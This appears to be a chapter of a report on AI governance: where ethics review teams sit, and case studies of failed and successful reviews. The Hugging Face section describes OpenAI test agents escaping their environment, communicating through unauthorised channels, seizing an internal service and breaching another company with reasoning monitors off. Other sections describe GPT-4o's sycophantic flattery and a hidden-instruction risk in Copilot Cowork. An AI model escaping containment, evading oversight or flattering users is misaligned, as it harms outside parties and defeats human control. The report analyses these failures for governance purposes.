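Suppose the company employs both. If the first specialist passes everything she notices to the second, the company has to face 72% of the problems (0.8 × 0.9). But if she is afraid of her manager and passes on only half, the figure drops to 36%, which is worse than either specialist working alone. The second specialist would do better to look for problems as well. The example suggests that where the first specialist sits matters less than who appraises her. She can work among the engineers if somebody outside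 the product group sets her pay and she can send results to the review board without her manager's approval.

Google's latest transfer shows that moving specialists away from engineers doesn't automatically make them independent. Managers in global affairs don't build Gemini, so they have less reason to protect its launch date. But their division has to persuade governments that Google is handling AI well, and a finding that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon would be awkward for it too. The 90 staff may have exchanged one conflict of interest for another and also lost access to the engineers. Google could reply that lobbyists who promise governments careful testing have a strong reason to want the tests done properly.

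Written access rights would reduce the danger wherever the team is placed in the company. Google could guarantee that the testers receive each new version of a model when other DeepMind staff do, attend planning meetings, and send their findings straight to DeepMind's Launch Review forum. It could also let the 90 staff appeal to a named executive if a Gemini team refused a request for information. Without such rights, their access would depend on friendships with former colleagues, which tend to fade as people change jobs.

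### How a tier can survive only on the chart

A reorganisation can weaken a governance structure without removing any part of it from the organisation chart, most simply through staff cuts. If ten reviewers each work 1,500 hours a year and handle 500 projects, they have 30 hours for each project. If the company cuts the team to three, they have nine hours, but the company can still truthfully report that it reviewed all 500. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team continued to exist for five months after cuts left it with seven people, but those seven found that they could barely carry out their plans.

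Lost access is harder to notice. After a reorganisation, a launch forum could keep the same weekly meeting and the same form while the people who test for biological risks saw each model two weeks later than before. They would have time for fewer tests, and the forum's members might not know which ones were missing.

Decision rights can also disappear because nobody remembers to transfer them. Responsible Innovation's reviewers could ask a product team for substantial rework. When reviewers like these join a much larger department, a product manager in a hurry may wonder whether their requests can still delay a launch, and will probably assume they can't if nobody has written it down. A company can prevent this by listing the old team's decision rights before the move and naming the new holder of each. It should also list unfinished cases and conditions, since a promise to retest a model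 in six months is easily forgotten when the person who demanded it has left.

Outsiders can't see most of this directly, but they can check some public signs:

- whether the company names the person who took over each duty, or only the departments that took the staff;
- whether it keeps publishing comparable figures, as Google did when it reported hundreds of reviews for 2022 and more than 500 for 2023;
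- whether senior posts survive (for example, whether anyone at DeepMind still has King's job when Google publishes its next annual report);
- whether test results for chemical and biological risks come out with each new model or weeks afterwards;
- whether job adverts place safety staff under a product executive, a risk officer or a head of public policy;
- whether the company still discloses projects that it changed, delayed or refused.

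Any one of these changes can be misleading. A company might stop counting reviews because it has automated them, or lose a senior person who wanted to do something else. Several changes in the same year would be more worrying, especially if they came soon after executives told staff to move faster.

### Whose job it becomes

When Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, it said that staff in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI were accountable for putting its principles into practice "along with all of us at Microsoft". This reflects the usual argument for dispersing ethics staff, that responsible AI should be part of everyone's job rather than left to a few specialists. Critics reply that the responsibility soon falls to the engineers, because they are the only people certain to be there when a problem appears.

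The case for dispersing ethics work is stronger than it may sound. A team of thirty can't cover a company that ships thousands of AI features, and some product teams will hand all their ethics work to a central team if there is one. Google more than doubled the number of reviews it did in the year it was spreading them across the company. Microsoft, which has champions in its product groups, now reviews dozens of generative AI products and features a week. These figures don't measure the quality of the reviews, but they suggest that dispersal doesn't always make the work disappear.

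Suppose the company building the CV-screening feature breaks up its ethics office and sends a statistician to the hiring product team. If she keeps half her time for testing, and a review board outside the team must still approve the launch, the engineers are better off than when the office existed. She compares the results for men and women in her first month instead of two weeks before the deadline, and the board sees what she found.

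In the other version, she joins as an ordinary data scientist, and the company drops the review board because everyone is now responsible. She plans to run the comparison, but her manager needs her to fix a bug for the large customer. If she does run it, she takes the result to the product manager, who makes the same decision she would have made before. The engineers gain a knowledgeable colleague but lose the outside memo showing that someone had raised a concern.

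Microsoft is closer to the first version. It kept a central office with rules and later gave champions a part in reviews, although it dismissed people who had been good at explaining those rules. Meta's 2023 statement fits either version. At the time, separate product-risk assessors still had to approve many updates, but Meta has since automated much of that work. OpenAI kept a head of safety and a directors' committee, so its engineers can still escalate a problem, provided the specialists in between have time to examine it.

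None of these companies has published how many problems it caught before and after breaking up a team, so outsiders can compare the arrangements but not the results. The companies could assess the effect more easily by asking each transferred specialist, a year later, how many days she spent on responsible AI in the last month and who could act on her findings. If she spent one day on it and only her product manager saw the findings, the work has gone back to the engineers.

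## What happened when the tiers were tested

Large AI developers publish much more about how they review products than about what the reviews achieve. But a few incidents have become public in enough detail to trace who knew about a problem, who decided what to do and what changed afterwards. Four of them went badly, although the companies already had reviewers whose job was to prevent such problems.

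### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, they agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, which was supposed to happen before a model's first release or its use in a later product.

The next year, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who didn't know they were using it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

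According to Fortune (2023), users in India appeared to have encountered Microsoft's chatbot months before it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape from its search engine. After that conversation, Semafor reported in February 2023 that early testers had complained of problems, and that Microsoft had not at first disclosed the Indian test or what it learned from it.

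The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also warned Microsoft not to launch the chatbot more widely too soon. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays that report and adds that Microsoft limited the chatbot's responses once it began behaving strangely.

Microsoft has said that GPT-4 went through the joint review process. This fits The New Yorker's account if the review came after the Indian test. It's also possible that someone at Microsoft thought a small test didn't count as a release and so didn't need approval. The public accounts don't identify that person, so it's hard to tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate decision to ignore the board.

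A joint board also has no shared boss to appeal to when one company ignores it. If a product manager ignores her own company's review board, the board can complain to an executive in charge of both, but nobody was in charge of both Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI could object, but Microsoft ran Bing, so OpenAI would have needed a contract or a technical lock on the model to stop the test.

### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

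On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

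OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

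OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor check for flattery, because people tend to like it and may rate a model more highly for it. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks made the problem worse. The testers were the only people in the process whose job was to judge whether the model behaved well rather than whether users enjoyed it.

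Still, hindsight can make the decision look worse than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If the testers had been uneasy about all five and four had turned out fine, it would have been reasonable to discount their unease. Ignoring them was much worse if this was the only time they had complained. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers object, or how many of them objected to this update.

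OpenAI promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early. With these changes, a tester's vague worry is a recognised reason to delay a release. But OpenAI's account uses "we" for everyone involved, so it's unclear who overruled the testers in April or who would decide next time.

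### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's rules on what its chatbots could say, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. The rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

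Reuters revealed the rules in August 2025, in a story that Global News reprinted as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said those passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that the company had not enforced its policies consistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

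Later, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Meta had updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about romance and self-harm. Senator Edward Markey's office published a letter to Meta citing the Reuters story.

The rules were probably approved in one of two ways. The approvers may have missed a few terrible examples in a very long document, each assuming that someone else had read that part, or they may have read the examples and accepted them. The document distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable ways for a chatbot to describe a child's appearance, so whoever drafted it had thought about the subject, but that doesn't prove that the chief ethicist or the lawyers had.

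If nobody read the passage, Meta could address the problem by making one named person responsible for each chapter. More signatures wouldn't have helped if everybody read it, and Meta would have needed reviewers with different priorities, such as child-safety specialists from outside the company. People signed these rules, and Meta's AI-assisted reviews are a separate process, so automation isn't to blame here.

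The rules probably also made it harder for people lower down to object. Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the Reuters story, told Tech Policy Press that Meta had written the document as a reference for employees and for the contractors who moderate and train its AI. A contractor who was uncomfortable with a chatbot's reply could check the document and find that the reply was acceptable. Meta had taken the decision away from its engineers and made a worse one than many of them probably would have.

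### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on these models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI published a technical report in August that makes it possible to follow what its staff knew.

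| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel to communicate, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The significance of this had not reached the leaders who handled the incident in July |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to a test whose agents were using such a channel | They advised that the test didn't need to stop |
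| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and fixed known weaknesses |
| 7 July | The repaired service was running again | The security tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

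Two groups at OpenAI had noticed before July that the agents were communicating, but the company says the leaders in charge on 5 July did not see how important this was. They therefore treated the problem as a damaged service, repaired it and let the tests continue. Someone who had read the May, June and July findings together would have had a much stronger case for keeping the tests off.

The models also ran with fewer safeguards than the public versions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used software to monitor the written reasoning of many models during training, but not in these tests. According to a Reuters report cited by The Decoder, people familiar with the company's training procedures said its staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests.

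OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and when a tool alerted the on-call staff on 27 June, they investigated, found the right test and let it run.

Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Like a release gate, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Its account of the July restart describes the repairs but doesn't name the person who approved the restart.

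OpenAI's formal steps for releasing a model would not necessarily have caught this, because nobody was trying to release one. OpenAI put its investigation and repairs through its usual safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group and the directors' Safety and Security Committee. These bodies are well placed to judge a finished model, but the directors can't respond to an alert on a Saturday in June unless somebody tells them about it.

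Executives later made expensive decisions. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused one kind of training for the models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. So the company had the power to stop work all along, but nobody used it in response to the warnings from May and June.

Outsiders examined only part of the incident. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study events between 7 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents behaved. The warnings in May and June fall outside those dates, so the main public account of why staff didn't act on them comes from OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company,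 and other states have asked it to preserve documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Axios). Investigators may eventually be able to name the people who made the decisions.

### Warnings that went nowhere

| | Bing in India | GPT-4o update | Meta's chatbot rules | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who spotted the risk? | OpenAI, reportedly, and later some users | Some expert testers, without identifying it | Nobody inside Meta, as far as is publicly known | An internal team, then on-call staff |
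| Who decided? | Somebody at Microsoft | Somebody at OpenAI | Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist | On-call staff in June; the person who approved the July restart is unnamed |
| Who could stop it? | The joint board, on paper | Whoever approved the launch, but not the testers | Presumably any of the main approvers | Unclear enough that OpenAI is now defining it |
| Who answered for it? | No named person | The company, in public | A spokesman, to reporters | The company, and perhaps state investigators will find individuals |

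In three of the four cases, somebody gave or received a warning in time. Training engineers to recognise more risks would probably not have helped much there, because the failure came after the warning. OpenAI's advice to Microsoft wasn't binding, its testers' impressions couldn't block a launch, and its security staff had no rule for when to stop a test.

Accidents that followed ignored warnings don't show that companies usually notice risks and then ignore them. Investigators search the records for warnings after an accident, and in a large company they almost always find some. The same kinds of alerts and complaints also turn up in weeks when nothing goes wrong. And if nobody noticed a risk, journalists have no ignored warning to write about.

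Two of the four cases began as tests. Microsoft's test involved real people, and OpenAI's ended up affecting another company's computers. A company that requires approval only for a "release" leaves its staff to decide what counts as one, and the people running a test have an obvious reason to think theirs doesn't. It would be safer to require approval whenever a new model can affect anyone outside the team, including by escaping, whatever the team calls the project.

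The public record also doesn't name an individual who made the final decision in any of these cases. Meta's chief ethicist comes closest, but was one of several approvers. Companies may know internally who decided, and they have good reasons not to expose a junior employee to public anger. But if they don't know, the next review will also lack an identifiable decision-maker.

### Cases where review changed the result

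Companies have also turned down business or changed products because of a review. Microsoft refused a Californian police department that wanted to use facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2019 that officers would have scanned the face of everyone they pulled over. Microsoft concluded that police would stop innocent women and people from minorities for questioning more often, because developers had trained the technology mostly on pictures of white men.

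This is good evidence that Microsoft gave up a sale over a foreseeable harm. It is weaker evidence about the tiers, because Smith described the refusal as the company's decision. An engineer, a reviewer or Smith himself could have been the first to object.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw tools that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, and that a facial expression may not mean the same thing in different places. Microsoft closed the tools to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using them.

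That decision could count as a success for Microsoft's review process, because a review removed a doubtful product that was making money. But Microsoft had already been selling the product for years, so an account that starts when the tools first went on sale, rather than in 2022, could count the decision as a failure.

The latest case studies from Microsoft describe smaller changes. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, identified several risks in Copilot Cowork, the email and calendar agent. One was that someone could trick the agent into following instructions hidden in a web page or document. The product team then tested for this and added safeguards. For example, the agent needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything, and it refuses to assess an individual employee's performance. Microsoft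 offered the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

The Office of Responsible AI and the product team worried that Copilot Health might rely on poor sources or answer before it had enough information. For example, somebody who asks about a sore calf may not think to mention a recent long flight, which could point to a blood clot. The team therefore made the tool ask follow-up questions and show answers written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. More than 250 clinicians also evaluated it. Microsoft released it first to selected American adults because they were the people the company had studied.

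A third change came mainly from the people building the image generator MAI-Image-1. While testing it, they noticed that it might draw children when nobody had asked for any, for example when asked for "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Teams of assessors reviewed the results at each release checkpoint, but the engineers seem to have found this problem themselves.

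These examples are more useful than a general promise to be responsible because each one describes a risk and a change, but they don't show what would have happened without the review. Asking permission before sending an email is a fairly obvious feature, and the Cowork team might have added it anyway. A hurried product team seems more likely to have skipped the limits on Copilot Health, but that is a guess. Microsoft also chose which of its hundreds of Sensitive Uses cases to publish.

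### Why the cases don't add up to a success rate

Comparing the number of refusals with the number of failures would mostly show which cases people happened to hear about.

Few stopped projects become public, and some are never proposed because an engineer knows the board would refuse them. Deterring these proposals may be one of the most valuable things a review board does, but they can't be counted because they leave no record.

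Failures become public in a more haphazard way. Reuters obtained Meta's document, and users complained about Bing. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then published far more detail than the law required, as Platformer points out. According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Without that incident, we might not have heard about the others for some time, if ever.

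Microsoft's report also describes a failure, though the company could hardly have kept it secret because outside researchers had discovered it. Attackers could have used Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main log that customers check. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries and found no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

Public databases of AI incidents don't solve this, because they depend largely on news coverage. *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation* (2025), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, states that Meta's rules "led to direct harm", but the Reuters story it resembles is mainly about what the rules permitted. Counting such entries would measure journalists' interest at least as much as harm.

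The public record can make a board that stops more harmful projects look less effective, as an invented example shows. Two companies each have 50 harmful projects. The first company's board stops 40, and the second's stops ten. The first company makes a famous chatbot, so reporters discover eight of the ten harmful products it releases. The second sells obscure software to other businesses, and reporters discover only four of its 40. Each company publishes three stories about projects it stopped.

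| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful projects stopped | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| True success rate | 80% | 20% |
| Published successes | 3 | 3 |
| Publicly known failures | 8 | 4 |
| Apparent success rate | 27% | 43% |

The worse company looks better to outsiders, and collecting more news stories wouldn't correct the error, because reporters would keep finding a larger share of the better company's failures.

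The example also assumes that every project the board stopped would have caused harm, but some would have been fine. A board that refused everything would have a perfect safety record while denying people useful products. These losses go unreported, even when an overcautious board rejects a medical tool that would have helped thousands of patients.

Judging a review board also requires knowing what would have happened to similar products without it. Suppose a company has 10 incidents a year, introduces a board, and has 15 the following year. The board may have made things worse, or the company may have released three times as many products and avoided another 15 incidents. No public study provides this comparison for any large AI developer, and the four failures can't provide it because they all happened at companies that had reviewers.

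Even so, one accident is enough to prove that a particular safeguard can fail. The Hugging Face incident shows that a company can have a safety committee of directors and still restart a dangerous test, and OpenAI didn't need a success rate to decide that it should change its rules. But individual cases can't show whether tiers prevent more harm than a single ethics office, or how much more.

### What it would take to find out

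A company would first have to keep a record of every AI project, including those that never reached the review board. For each project, it would record the risk someone assigned before the review and the outcome: approved, changed, delayed, refused, overruled or withdrawn. It would also need to follow products for a fixed period after release, perhaps a year, and count incidents the same way for all of them. Ideally, the people judging the incidents wouldn't know which products had been through a full review.

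The best comparison would be an experiment in which a company randomly assigned moderate-risk projects to a full or a shorter review. This would be wrong for a model that might help somebody build a weapon, but it seems acceptable for projects where experts already disagree about whether a full review is worthwhile.

An experiment comparing short reviews with full ones would have to be large. If 2% of products caused a serious incident after a short review and 1% did after a full one, the company would need about 2,300 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft reviews nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features a year, so it would need almost two years to run the experiment, even if all of them could be included. A smaller developer would have to pool its data with others.

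Companies unwilling to assign reviews at random could introduce a new review process in a few divisions at a time and compare them with the divisions still waiting. A company whose triage form produces a score could also compare projects just above the cut-off for a full review with those just below it. If 60 points sends a project to the board, a project with 59 is probably much like one with 61. This works only if teams don't know the cut-off, because otherwise some will adjust their answers to score just below it.

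Serious accidents are too rare for any of these methods to be of much use for the most dangerous models. For those, companies could instead count near misses, such as a model reaching the internet without permission in a test. They could record how often staff escalated a near miss, how long the report took to reach someone with the power to stop the work, and what that person did. OpenAI's records for May and June 2026 would include at least two near misses. As with escalations, a high count may only mean that a team looks harder, so the time from discovery to decision is probably a better measure.

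A company could test its review process without waiting for accidents by giving the same 50 past projects to two panels of reviewers who can't talk to each other. If the panels disagree about 20 of them, a project's outcome depends heavily on who reviews it. Agreement wouldn't prove that the panels were right, since two groups of lawyers might both overlook the same technical flaw. The company could run the test in a few weeks, without publishing anything about its products.
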